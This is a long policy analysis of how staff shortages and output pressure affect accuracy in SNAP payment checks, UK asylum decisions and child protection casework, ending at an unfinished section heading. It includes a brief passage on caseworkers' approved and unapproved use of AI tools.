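SNAP's error rate rose from 7.36% in 2019 to 11.54% in 2022. There are no rates for 2020 and 2021 because Congress had relaxed the sampling rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists three likely causes of the rise: pandemic changes to eligibility and reporting, the return to the old rules, and understaffing. USDA also cites old computer systems and duplicate applications, which lengthen the queue when people hear nothing about their first application and submit another.

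The return to the old rules doesn't fit the timing of the jump in SNAP payment errors well. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* notes that most of the administrative waivers began to phase out only after the public health emergency ended in May 2023. The payment error rate had already jumped in the fiscal year that ended in September 2022, and it drifted down after the waivers ended. Some states gave up their waivers early, and unwinding them may have kept errors high in 2023. But the waivers themselves are a more plausible cause of the jump, since a household that skips an interview or a report is more likely to receive a benefit based on old information.

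Case complexity has a similar problem as an explanation. FRAC points out that errors are rare for a pensioner on a fixed income but common for a family with changing work hours and lodgers. This helps to explain why one state does worse than another in the same year, but it could explain a four-point jump in three years only if the mix of households had changed abruptly across the country.

New computer systems can change error rates abruptly, and FRAC says the largest increases often follow a botched launch. Such failures affect one state at a time. The Maryland Department of Human Services' *Maryland Delivers Nation-Leading Turnaround in SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2026) reports that the state's error rate fell from 35.56% in 2022 to 13.64% in 2024. A drop that large suggests a specific breakdown that the state could repair, though the department's figures do not identify it.

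Part of the national rise comes from a 2022 rule change, when USDA began counting some paperwork defects as payment errors even if the household had received the right amount. In one of FRAC's examples, a reviewer fails a case because the landlord's form lacks a phone number. In another, a family whose circumstances have not changed sends in its report on time, but a short-staffed office processes it late, and reviewers count every dollar paid after the due date as an error. Under this rule, a staff shortage raises the error rate even when every household gets the right amount.

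There is a clear way for staff shortages to raise error rates, but little direct measurement of the effect. Officials in Kansas told the auditors that about 30% of the workers who process applications had been leaving each year and that a new worker needs about a year to learn the job. If both figures are right, nearly a third of the posts are held at any time by people still learning a policy manual of almost 700 pages. Kansas accepts most of what applicants report unless a "prudent person" would find it questionable, so its checks depend on workers having enough time and experience to notice odd answers. Staffing may therefore also affect the errors attributed to recipients.

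But the Kansas auditors could not open the applications and relied on the agency's own account of what went wrong. Agencies have a reason to blame staffing, because it supports a request for money. The Congressional Research Service, USDA and FRAC also do not compare states that lost many workers with states that lost few. Staffing probably accounts for some of the rise, along with the waivers and the new counting rule, but the national series does not show how much each contributed.

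### Cutting staff without a surge

Agencies usually gain staff during a surge in claims, but Social Security, the American pension and disability programme, has been cutting staff since 2025 while its number of pensioners grows. In February of that year, the Social Security Administration announced that it would shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000. That summer it assigned about 1,000 field office workers to answer its national telephone line. Like the unemployment auditors in 2020, they moved to work where the public could see delays.

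Telephone waiting times respond to such a move within weeks, but payment errors take much longer to show up. The agency estimates them by re-examining a sample of payments each year and publishes the results well after the year has ended. An office that skips a check on a disabled person's earnings in mid-2025 may overpay for a long time before anyone notices, and the agency will usually then ask the person to repay the money. A better figure for answered calls is therefore weak evidence that the smaller workforce is still doing all of its former work.

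A tax and spending law of July 2025 lowers the federal share of states' costs for running SNAP from 50% to 25%, starting on 1 October 2026. Kansas and the federal government had been splitting about $30 million a year evenly. To keep the same offices open, Kansas will have to pay $22.5 million instead of $15 million. If it still pays $15 million, the total budget will fall by a third, to $20 million.

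### Penalties for errors from fiscal 2028

Until now, the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under the same law, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will pay part of them from 1 October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) describe the change in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes it.

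| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |
| 13.33% or more | None at first; payments start one or two years later |

For fiscal 2028, a state may use its error rate from either 2025 or 2026. On the 2025 rates, 35 states and Guam would have to pay a combined total of roughly $9 billion in the first year. Only nine states and the US Virgin Islands are below 6%. Six states and the District of Columbia have rates high enough to qualify for the delay.

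The argument for the penalties is that states used to have little financial reason to check carefully, apart from modest bonuses and fines. A state that hired another caseworker paid half of her salary and kept none of the benefit money she saved. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins, quoted by Payments Dive, called the latest error rates "further proof that state accountability is severely lacking". A state that pays 15% of benefits has much more at stake. Massachusetts, with a rate of 12.49%, could owe about $350 million in fiscal 2028. In GBH's *Understaffed DTA faces steep SNAP penalty risks* (2025), an advocate for more hiring said that 200 more caseworkers would cost around $30 million. If they brought the rate below 10%, the state would owe a third less, saving about $117 million a year.

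States have reacted to the law. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports a survey of 39 state agencies in May and June 2026. All of them said their legislature had passed or was seriously considering new spending on staff, systems or administration. Twenty-two had added or were considering more staff, and most were retraining workers based on errors that reviewers had found. New Jersey cut its error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year, which shows that a state can improve quickly. But the 2025 figures mostly reflect decisions made before the law passed, so neither New Jersey's improvement nor Maryland's can be attributed to the penalties.

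The case against financial penalties for errors is that they reduce the money states have for preventing errors. In the same survey, 16 states named freezing or reducing hiring as a risk once they have to share the cost of benefits. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that Ohio has replaced only $12.5 million of the estimated $38 million its counties will lose in federal administrative money. WWLP's *New error rate highlights risks for Massachusetts SNAP program* (2026) reports that Massachusetts was facing a reduction in caseworkers in July 2026, even though it could owe $350 million.

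Timing strengthens this objection. If a state had hired caseworkers in December 2025, five months after the law passed, they would have become proficient around December 2026, after the fiscal 2026 sample closed in September. That sample can decide the state's share of benefits for 2028 and will decide it for 2029, so most of the gain from hiring them would come in fiscal 2030. Before then, the state must find money for its share of benefits and for its larger share of the new workers' salaries.

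The steps between the tiers also make the penalty partly a matter of luck. Colorado's rate of 10.09% would cost it 15% of benefits, about $210 million. A rate one-tenth of a point lower would cost it about $140 million. Based on a rough calculation from the Kansas figures, a sample of about 1,100 payments has a margin of error of one and a half to two points either way, so chance alone could decide a state's tier. The delay for the worst performers can also penalise improvement. New Jersey may owe about $100 million because its rate fell, and would have owed nothing in the first year if the rate had stayed at 14.33%.

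### Accuracy by refusal

A state can also lower its error rate by making SNAP harder to get. Wrongful refusals do not count towards the rate. A separate sample measures them, but states face no comparable penalty based on its results.

This reverses the incentives in Prendergast's model, where only refusals draw complaints. Hundreds of millions of dollars now depend on a sample of a SNAP agency's approvals, while an appeal from a family it refuses costs it very little. An overloaded agency is therefore likely to drift towards refusing people over missing papers.

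Arizona looks like an example. It laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and shortly afterwards, once the law had passed, demanded much more documentation. Some applicants said they had to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived in their home. Others could not get through by phone for the compulsory interview. The number of Arizonans receiving SNAP fell by more than half in ten months, and the state has since withdrawn the rule about household members. Some of the decline came from the law's stricter work requirements and its end to eligibility for many immigrants, and nobody has counted how many of those who left were still entitled to benefits. But other states applied the same federal rules without losing half of their recipients, so Arizona's own procedures probably caused much of the decline.

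Some states have also accepted delays to improve accuracy, and 15 said in the APHSA survey that they had put less emphasis on paying benefits on time in order to concentrate on the error rate. The National Governors Association's *SNAP Payment Accuracy* recommends a less burdensome approach, in which a second person reviews a case before the decision only if software has flagged it as risky. Sixteen states already use such software. Lipsky's more hopeful readers would want this kind of triage, but it depends on how well the software identifies risky cases. States are also turning to automation more broadly, as Indiana once did with its caseworkers' jobs.

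USDA will publish the rates for fiscal 2026 by the end of June 2027, and many of them will probably fall. A lower rate could mean that better-trained caseworkers are making fewer mistakes, that agencies are turning away the households whose cases are hardest to get right, or that reviewers are again finding reasons to pass cases. Penalties and bonuses worth about $250 million over more than a decade were enough to distort the reported rates in the 2000s and early 2010s, and about $9 billion a year now depends on them. If agencies are turning households away, the separate measure of wrongful refusals would rise. To detect lenient reviewing, USDA would have to look for states whose reviewers keep finding fewer errors than its own staff find in the same cases.

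## Inspections of UK asylum decisions while the backlog was cleared

American agencies measure their own payment error rates, and several states distorted theirs. The Home Office also assesses its own asylum decisions, but the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) has visited its offices and examined case files too. ICIBI inspected asylum casework in 2017, 2020–21, 2023 and 2025, and published its latest findings in June 2026.

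In 2017 the Chief Inspector found the Home Office struggling to keep up with new asylum claims. By February 2023 more than 139,000 people were waiting for a first decision, and hotels for asylum claimants cost over £6 million a day. In December 2022 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promised to clear the "legacy backlog", the claims made before 28 June 2022, within a year. He had also promised to double the number of caseworkers and triple their productivity. By the end of November 2023 only 18,366 legacy claims were left, 82% fewer than in June 2022.

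In ICIBI's 2023 inspection, David Neal, then Chief Inspector, praised the staff's commitment but wrote that the Home Office had "sacrificed" routine quality checks for productivity. The Home Office replied in its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) that it had sped up "whilst maintaining the integrity of the system".

Many of the closed claims never received a decision on their merits. Since June 2022, 22% of all outcomes had been withdrawals, and the Home Office had put only one of these through formal quality assurance. Some claimants give up, but the department also treats a claim as withdrawn if the person misses an appointment or fails to return a form. Neal's inspectors heard of people whose claims had lapsed because they had not returned a questionnaire that never reached them. Withdrawals take caseworkers the least effort of any outcome. They are also hard to challenge,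 since the claimant has no refusal to appeal and must usually seek judicial review or claim again.

### Satisfactory, correct and wrong

The Home Office scores sampled decisions from 1 to 5 and wants 75% of them to score 1 or 2, which it counts as satisfactory. A 3 or 4 means the decision contains a serious error but its outcome is probably right. A 5 means the outcome is probably wrong or the decision contains an error on a special matter such as safeguarding.

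In 2021 the target also required that no sampled decision score 4 or 5, and ICIBI found that the Home Office had failed to meet this requirement in every quarter from July 2019 to December 2020. Neal still called the target unambitious, because it allowed one decision in four to contain a significant error. The department came close to the 75% target for decisions scoring 1 or 2, with 79% from January to March 2020 and 72% in 2020–21.

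The scores were much lower by the time the legacy backlog was gone. Inspectors calculated the latest scores from Home Office records. The last column gives the department's figure where there is one.

| Period | Decisions sampled | Scored 1 or 2 | Scored 3 or 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 1 or 2, by the Home Office's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% | 52% |
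| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% | – |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 62% |

The department's figures are seven or eight points higher than the inspectors' in both years, so the two counts improve by almost the same amount. The most likely reason for this steady gap is that the counts covered different teams. The inspectors left out the teams that handle detained claimants, unaccompanied children and secondary casework, as well as every entry from Liverpool and Solihull, where the records did not separate adults from children. An internal review in July 2025 also found data faults caused by a change of software, which may account for some of the gap.

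Comparisons with 2020 are less reliable because the Home Office changed how it measured quality in October 2022, according to *A quick one from me on the stats*, from the immigration policy newsletter Thoughts on Immigration. ICIBI treats the old and new scores as equivalent, but stricter marking could explain some of the fall from 72% to 45%.

The Home Office has since changed what it publishes. In its *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament dated 11 February, the minister Alex Norris explained that the 2024–25 figures were late because officials were reviewing the methodology and thresholds. The figures eventually published gave all five scores but counted 1 to 4 as correct, which left 6% of sampled decisions in each of the past two years as probably wrong or in breach of a special policy. A sample that is 54% satisfactory therefore counts as 94% correct. The five scores give readers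 more information than the single percentage did, and a badly argued decision can still be right. But Tuckett, the present Chief Inspector, warned that the new label could increase the proportion of poor decisions that pass as correct.

### Recruits who left after eleven months

Between January and September 2023 the Home Office hired over 800 caseworkers without testing whether they could analyse evidence, make decisions or write. It also did not properly warn them that they would hear accounts of trauma every day. To get them working sooner, it split the nine-week foundation course, so that some recruits learned only to interview and others only to decide. The number of support staff did not grow as fast. One new unit had 69 caseworkers, one administrator and no technical specialist (the senior colleague who answers questions and marks the samples). In ICIBI's July 2025 survey, 44% of caseworkers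 said nobody had mentored them.

*An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, also concludes that some recruits were ill-suited to complex decisions, that quality suffered, and that the problems spread to other parts of the system, including the tribunals.

Many recruits left. ICIBI counted 882 departures between April 2024 and May 2025 and put annual attrition at 42.2%, while the auditors put it at almost 35% for 2024–25. The inspectors' rate may be higher mainly because they did not adjust for the 14-month period. Dividing 882 by 42.2% implies a workforce of about 2,090, which is close to the actual number of caseworkers, and adjusting to 12 months lowers the rate to about 36%. The Home Office replied, correctly, that attrition was lower than in 2021, when it was about 45%.

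Managers told the auditors that a new caseworker needs seven months to become fully effective, and ICIBI found that those who leave typically do so after about 11. A typical leaver is therefore fully effective for around four months, after other staff have spent time training and checking them.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in quality came from the 2023 recruits. Most of the 311 caseworkers on performance plans had been hired through Jobcentre Plus or through mass campaigns that recruited for a grade rather than a job. But those campaigns supplied so much of the workforce that most of any group of caseworkers might have come through them. Home Office leaders told the auditors that they had gone back to stricter recruitment. In May 2025, ICIBI acknowledged changes but found that the department had never formally reviewed what went wrong.

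### Two hours to explain a claim

In 2023 the Home Office set the length of a substantive interview at two hours, which a caseworker could extend by 30 minutes with a specialist's approval. About four in five respondents to ICIBI's question thought two hours was too short for a thorough interview. Inspectors read files in which caseworkers had asked claimants to limit their answers and had left important facts unexplored. An internal Home Office team had found the same problems in autumn 2024, and caseworkers told the team they were short of time.

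The department disputes this description. It replied that a flexible model has allowed at least two and a half hours since November 2024, and up to three where needed. It also said that interviews averaged two hours and one minute over the six months to November 2025. More than half of the interviews in those months lasted over two hours, but the average was within a minute of the old limit, which suggests that staff were still working to it.

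Repeat interviews have become much more common. Between July 2019 and March 2020, when interviews had no time limit, 2.1% of them led to another. Between October 2024 and June 2025, the figure was 17.7%. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the older one covers only cases in which the first interview was too poor to support a decision, while the newer one also includes continuations held because the first interview reached the two-hour limit. The limit therefore caused some of the extra interviews. Poor first interviews still caused others, and in February 2025 up to 75% of supplementary interviews followed bad practice in the first one.

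The saving from shorter interviews may therefore be small. If 100 two-hour interviews lead to 18 more of the same length, the unit spends about 236 hours, or two hours and 21 minutes per claimant. It could have given everyone that long in the first place for the same staff time, without booking a second interpreter or making anyone tell the story twice. (Continuations may be shorter than two hours, in which case the break-even point is lower.)

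### Higher output targets, smaller samples

In July 2025 the Home Office raised its caseworkers' output targets, at a time when no core unit was meeting the quality target. A time-and-motion study later supported the new output targets, but the department made no matching change on quality. In the July survey, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that the targets were set at the right level. 84% believed senior managers put quantity first, and only 2% thought they put quality first. Senior managers told the inspectors that both mattered equally.

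The caseworkers' incentives pointed the other way, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument. A manager sees the number of decisions every week but learns about their quality from a small routine sample, which the Home Office cut from 3.5% of decisions to 2%.

Suppose a unit makes 1,000 decisions a month, and 75% of them deserve a 1 or a 2. (The core units probably average about 800.) A 2% sample contains 20 decisions, and the margin of error is

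1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.19

so the monthly score could easily come out anywhere between 56% and 94%. At 3.5% the sample has 35 decisions and the margin is about 14 points. With 20 cases, a unit that truly stands at 75% will appear to miss its target in nearly four months out of ten, and a unit that has slipped to 65% will appear to meet it in one month out of four. Adding up a year's samples narrows the margin to five or six points, but by then many of the caseworkers who made the decisions have left.

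Routine sampling covers too few decisions per caseworker to show managers who is struggling. The Home Office had 2,113 caseworkers at the end of September 2025 and made 11,950 decisions that month, fewer than six each. At that rate, someone who stays 11 months makes about 62 decisions, and a 2% sample includes about one of them. Senior colleagues also review other work, particularly that of new staff.

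Two things count in the department's favour. The national figure hardly suffers, because 3,040 decisions give a margin of less than two points. And the Home Office began sampling 2% of interviews at the same time, so a unit handling 1,000 claims now gets about 40 routine reviews where the old decision target asked for 35. Since a poor interview can spoil a decision that reads well, moving some reviewers there makes sense. The decision sample was already thin when it mattered most, though. The whole 2023–24 sample of 998 would amount to only 2% of the decisions made in the last quarter of 2023 alone. (The sample leaves out some teams that the total includes, so this is a rough comparison.)

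The change to the target is less reassuring. After the 2023 inspection, ICIBI recommended that the Home Office sample all types of interview and decision, including withdrawals, to meet its 3.5% target. The department accepted the recommendation, marked it as complete in November 2024 and then lowered the target.

The inspectors are losing capacity too. Bolt, Tuckett's predecessor, wrote in 2025 that the inspectorate's budget no longer paid for its agreed staff of 30, and that it would have to inspect less. The Home Office accepted all three recommendations of the 2026 report in full, including one to restore quality as a key component alongside productivity, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*.

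### Approved and unapproved AI tools

Caseworkers short of time have also turned to AI. By July 2025 every unit had Asylum Policy Search, an approved tool for finding guidance, and 95 of the 252 caseworkers in ICIBI's survey had used it. Six had used a second tool that summarises case files, which the Home Office was still testing. Of those who answered, 72 agreed that the tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information and 21 disagreed. Fifty-five agreed that the tools made them more productive and 38 disagreed.

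In the same survey, 38 caseworkers reported using an AI tool other than the approved search tool, which many of them had also used. The department does not allow staff to use Microsoft's Copilot for interviewing or decision-making, but the inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Unit managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases.

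Routine sampling is a poor way to find the rest. If a chatbot had helped to write 5% of a unit's letters, a monthly sample of 20 would contain one on average, but 36% of samples would contain none. With samples of 35, 17% would contain none. The assessor, who marks the reasoning, might also miss a chatbot's involvement in a sampled letter, because a chatbot can produce a fluent refusal from a poor interview. Similarly, if a summary leaves out a fact and the caseworker doesn't open the full notes, the decision may be wrong even though the letter reads well.

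### Did hurried decisions become wrong decisions?

The Home Office's scores do not show that its caseworkers got more cases wrong when it hurried. Among sampled decisions, the share scored 5 stayed at 6 or 7% in all three periods, while 40 to 48% were unsatisfactory although the assessor thought the outcome correct. If the scores are accurate, the rush produced badly argued letters more than wrong outcomes.

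The assessors probably judged the outcomes too favourably. They work from the file, and if a caseworker cut the interview short, the file may lack the fact that would have changed the decision. The Chief Casework Team's 2025 exercise also gives reason to doubt their view, since 37 of 47 sampled grants lacked enough evidence to decide. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share among the 348 grants it came from was probably above 65%. But those 348 were a tiny part of the tens of thousands of grants that year, and if the team picked grants that already looked doubtful, we could infer little about the others from the result. When a file lacks enough evidence, nobody can tell from it whether the claim was genuine.

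Some files may contain little detail because caseworkers used a shortcut to record decisions. The inspectors found that 11 of the 102 cases they read had gone through a streamlined process, although the Home Office had told them it was not using one. Many had no note explaining the decision. The department replied that caseworkers had recorded their reasons elsewhere in the computer system, and that it had ended the practice for adults in August 2025.

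The timing doesn't fit the simple account well either. The number of cases awaiting a first decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, and quality improved over the same period. Staff had also described relentless pressure for output in the 2021 inspection, when the scores were between 72% and 79%. Because the pressure existed before quality fell and continued during the recovery, it cannot be the whole cause. The changes in 2023 were the influx of untested recruits, the split training, the two-hour limit and perhaps the marking. The partial recovery would then reflect recruits gaining experience, the weakest leaving, and an improvement plan that the Home Office started in March 2025. This resembles what Frakes and Wasserman found among patent examiners, whose decisions got worse when their time was cut and improved as they learned to work within the new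 limits.

The least-work hypothesis fits the evidence poorly here. It tentatively predicted that overloaded caseworkers would grant more claims because refusals need reasons that can survive a tribunal. In 2023 the Home Office granted over 13,000 adults asylum through a simplified process, but that was its policy for nationalities that nearly always succeed. Refusals later outnumbered grants. *The sorry state of the UK asylum system*, a briefing from the immigration law website Free Movement, reports that the share of first decisions granting protection fell from 76% in 2022 to 45% in the year to September 2025. For Afghans it fell from 96% to 40% within a year.

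The grant rate also fell because the Nationality and Borders Act raised the standard of proof for claims made from 28 June 2022 and the mix of nationalities changed. But caseworkers had also stopped hearing about lost appeals, because the new computer system could not send the results back to their units, and this weakened the fear of challenge that the prediction relied on. The inspections found evidence of both poorly supported grants and unsound refusals, which fits the simpler idea that rushed, inexperienced people make more mistakes of every kind.

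### The queue that moved to the tribunal

New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to well over 29,000 in 2023–24, by ICIBI's count. Most of the increase is explained by the number of refusals rather than by bad decisions. The Home Office had refused few people while it worked through the claims it was likely to grant, and then refused 19,997 in the last three months of 2023. In the two years from October 2023, the tribunal received about 76 appeals for every 100 refusals. At that rate, that quarter's refusals would produce around 15,000 appeals, or about 70% of the year's increase.

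The next jump has the same explanation.

| Year to September | Refusals | Appeals | Appeals per 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49,462 | 37,532 | 76 |
| 2025 | 75,354 | 57,184 | 76 |

Refusals and appeals both grew by 52%. If worse refusal letters had led a larger share of people to appeal, the appeal rate in the last column would have risen. But refused claimants have so much to lose that most would appeal against a good letter too, so the steady rate doesn't show that the letters were as good as before.

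Poor decisions can still add to the queue when the Home Office refuses people it should have granted asylum. The Home Office made about 133,500 grants and refusals in the year to September 2025. Had it still granted 76% of them, it would have refused about 32,000 people instead of 75,000, and the tribunal would have received about 33,000 fewer appeals, a reduction of well over half. That is an upper limit on the effect of error, because the stricter law and the different claimants account for some of the fall in the grant rate. ICIBI did not try to measure the effect of error and said that more work was needed.

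Appeal results suggest that the error rate is not trivial. Judges decided 49% of the asylum appeals that ended between July and September 2025, and claimants won 39% of those. Another 37% of appeals were withdrawn, and Free Movement thinks the vast majority of these ended because the Home Office had withdrawn its own decision. A Home Office unit also reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a judge, and 74% of those it withdrew in 2024 had been incorrect or partly flawed. These figures are all far above 6%, but they come from contested refusals, which are the most likely to contain mistakes, and an appeal may succeed on evidence that the caseworker never had.

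Clearing the backlog of first decisions has added to the backlog of appeals. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell from just under 125,000 to about 64,000 between 2024 and 2025, according to *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog* (2026) by the Migration Observatory, an Oxford research group. The Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* shows that open protection cases in the tribunal rose from 6,319 in June 2022 to 87,450 in March 2026. In September 2025 an appeal took 60 weeks on average.

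The government often houses and supports people while they wait. In 2024–25 it spent about £3.4 billion on that, excluding unaccompanied children, and £367 million on asylum casework. Spending a tenth more on casework, about £37 million, would pay for itself if better decisions cut the housing and support bill by just over 1%. Ministers wanted speed because of the same bill, since claimants also need housing while they wait for a careful first decision.

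Appeal judges are now under pressure to hurry too. Since 12 August 2026, a 24-week timeframe has applied to certain appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation, according to *Decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026) by GMIAU, a legal advice charity in Manchester. The government also plans to give asylum appeals to a new body of professional adjudicators. The tribunal is short of judges, and many claimants have no lawyer, which slows hearings and makes good cases harder to win. If appeals begin to fail more often, as they did at the American Board after 2002, that alone will not show that the Home Office's refusals have improved.

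## Child protection: staffing statistics and reviews of failures

An assessor can re-read an asylum file and judge whether the caseworker had good grounds for the decision. Child protection files are harder to assess because a caseworker who looked only briefly will have recorded little that seems alarming, even if the child was in danger. Most of the evidence on overload therefore comes from statistics that compare staffing with confirmed or repeated abuse, and from inquiries into cases that ended badly.

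### Where a heavy caseload bites

Overload can affect a report before anyone visits the family. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making* (Gibbs, Coughlan et al., 2025) reviews 39 studies of how social workers decide about neglect. In one study, a social worker explained that staff with heavy workloads "only have time to take the most in need", and that the office would decline a borderline report several times before acting on it. Staff must screen the report again each time it comes back, much as the Patent Office's hasty rejections create more work later.

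The first visit is less likely to be skipped than other checks, because managers can track it. New York City aims to respond to a report within 24 hours and must finish the investigation within 60 days, so supervisors can see which cases are late. Caseworkers under pressure have more reason to save time on steps that have no deadline of their own, such as calling the child's teacher. In one of the reviewed studies, social workers complained that their managers prioritized finishing assessments on time over doing them well.

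Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 39 studies, including nine on stress and workload. These nine consistently suggested that workers under pressure intervene over neglect only when a case is more serious. Some workers become desensitised and start to see neglect as normal. None of the 39 studies compared decisions with what later happened to the children, so the review cannot show how much harm the higher threshold does.

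*A Study of Child Protective Workload for the Administration of Children's Services*, by Chapin Hall, a research centre that New York City hired, broke an investigation into hundreds of tasks. Closing or transferring the case often took more staff time than any other phase, because the caseworker has to complete a risk assessment, justify the finding and write a summary. Ruling out an allegation can also take extra interviews. Closing reports as unfounded, which the least-work hypothesis predicted overloaded staff would do, therefore saves time only if they skip this work.

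*Caseload Size in Best Practice* (Tittle, 2002) describes a practice that a researcher found in Californian foster care in the 1970s and called "banking children". If a child seemed settled in a foster home, the caseworker stopped making the required visits and spent the time on other children. This is triage, but it relies on the child still being as well as they were at the last visit.

### Where the recommended caseloads come from

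The best-known American caseload limits come from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), an association of child welfare agencies. Gara's *HB 436*, a 2006 bill to write these limits into Alaskan law, came with the association's list of them.

| Work | Recommended maximum for one worker | Year of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 12 active cases a month | 1999 |
| Continuing work with families | 17 families | 1999 |
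| Both together | 10 families and 4 investigations | 1999 |
| Foster care | 12 to 15 children | 1995 |

The range of 12 to 15 children was written for foster care, although people often quote it as a limit for child protection in general. The Academy for Professional Excellence's *CWDS Research Summary Caseload Standards and Weighting* (2021) also lists a limit of 18 children from the Council on Accreditation and a proposal of 13 to 24 cases for California.

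The CWLA writes its standards with agency representatives and national experts, who also review the research. That research was limited, and the closest thing to an empirical basis in Tittle's review is the Oregon Project of the 1970s, which tried to reduce the number of children wrongly placed in foster care. The project found that workers did best with about 15 children, but its most productive worker handled between 3 and 56 cases at a time, and the number of court hearings mattered a great deal. Tittle concluded that the effect of caseload size on children was uncertain.

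Later research supports the limits mainly as a measure of how much work staff can get through. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Workload Management in Child Welfare*, surveyed 1,244 caseworkers in a Midwestern state. Those with more than 12 investigations were more likely to work overtime and to call their workload unmanageable. That state counts each child as a case, whereas the CWLA counts each family, so a family with four children is four cases in that state but one under the CWLA standard. In *Caseload & Workload*, the CWLA acknowledges that a number is not enough and advises agencies to measure how long the work takes locally. It is replacing its caseload limits with standards based on workload and outcomes.

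Averages can also hide the heaviest caseloads. In August 2004, Alaska's front-line workers averaged 18 cases each, against a standard of about 15. The only worker in Dillingham had 52, while the only worker in Unalaska had none.

Well-publicised child deaths have frequently led to class-action lawsuits, and the settlements often set legally binding caseload limits, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's federal brief *Caseload and Workload Management* (2010). New Jersey agreed to such limits. In March 2006 more than 100 of its caseworkers had over 30 families each, and by June 2009 none did. The state also reported better safety results, but it had hired hundreds of people, retrained its staff and introduced a new way of working in the same years, so the results cannot be credited to the lower caseloads alone. Chapin Hall searched for caseload practices with rigorous evidence of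 making children safer and found none. The child protection literature it searched has no equivalent of the randomised trial in Vienna's employment office.

### Fewer confirmed reports

If overloaded caseworkers investigate less thoroughly, they should confirm fewer reports. Lwin, Fallon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Multilevel Examination of Whether Child Welfare Worker Characteristics Predict the Substantiation*, using a 2008 survey of Canadian investigations outside Quebec. Their final model covers 4,327 children and 567 workers and adjusts for differences between cases, such as the child's age, the parents' problems, the family's finances and whether a professional made the report.

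Workers with more than 13 cases had 0.59 times the odds of confirming a report compared with workers who had 13 or fewer. Workers in the survey confirmed 56% of reports overall. If the less busy group confirmed reports at that rate, the busier group would have confirmed about 43%.

The result fits the least-work hypothesis, but the pattern is inconsistent. Caseload was not significantly related to confirmation before the adjustments. The model also includes separate steps at 9 and 18 cases, and neither is significant, although an effect of overload should grow with the load. Among workers with more than two years' experience, those with ten or more cases confirmed more reports than those with fewer, which is the opposite pattern. The survey recorded no later outcomes, so Lwin and colleagues could not tell whether the busy workers were missing abuse or the others were confirming too many reports.

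Confirmed cases of child sexual abuse in the United States fell 40%, from about 149,800 in 1992 to 89,355 in 2000, according to the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. One possible explanation was that overloaded agencies were confirming fewer cases. *Are Increased Worker Caseloads in State Child Protective Service Agencies* (Almeida, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) examined state records from 1997 to 2002, the later part of the decline. Agencies had added caseworkers, and the average caseload had fallen. Heavier caseloads were also associated with more confirmed sexual abuse, whereas overload should have produced less. Almeida and colleagues concluded that the abuse itself had become rarer, perhaps because of prevention programmes and the imprisonment of more offenders.

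The link between caseload and confirmed abuse is weak evidence by itself, since states with more abuse will tend to have busier caseworkers. The fall in caseloads is more persuasive, because if staff had more time per case and still confirmed fewer cases, a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the national trend.

The American and Canadian findings can both be true. Gibbs and colleagues cite research showing that office conditions affect responses to neglect more than responses to sexual abuse. A caseworker short of time will probably still act on an allegation of rape, but may not follow up on a dirty house or a missed medical appointment. A statistic for the most serious cases can therefore hold steady while checks on other cases weaken.

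### Staffing and repeated harm in Quebec

To learn what happened to children whose cases were closed, researchers need to match staffing with later reports, because confirmation rates don't measure this. Esposito, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) did so in *Workforce and welfare* for 720,681 children whom Quebec's child protection system first assessed between 2000 and 2017. About a quarter of them (176,555) had a further confirmed report before they turned 18 or the study period ended. The share would be higher if the study had followed every child to adulthood.

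Esposito and colleagues counted the workers who evaluate reports in each service area, relative to the number of children living there. After controlling for the area's social and economic vulnerability, they found that children in areas with fewer workers were more likely to have another confirmed report. Adding staffing to the model reduced its unexplained variation by 28.5%. This figure measures how much staffing helps to account for the pattern, not the share of repeat cases that hiring would prevent.

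Quebec's understaffed areas recorded more repeated abuse than better-staffed ones, even though they probably undercounted it if busy workers there confirmed fewer reports, as in the rest of Canada. However, the study did not assign staff at random, and areas that struggle to recruit social workers may also be short of doctors, nurseries or family support, which could affect children directly.

Caseworkers' experience may matter as well as their number. Zhou, McClanahan and Zhang (2026), in *CPS Case Intensity, Workload, and Outcomes*, analysed one American state's records from 2017 to 2024. They found that a caseworker's time in the job was related to what happened after an investigation, even after accounting for differences between children and cases. The strongest predictors of further involvement were the child's age, the number of alleged abusers and their relationship to the child.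 In Canada, Lwin and colleagues found that workers with two years' experience or less confirmed reports more often, and suggested that newer staff are more cautious. High turnover could therefore raise confirmations while heavy caseloads lower them, and agencies losing staff usually have both problems.

### A death in New York and the surge that followed

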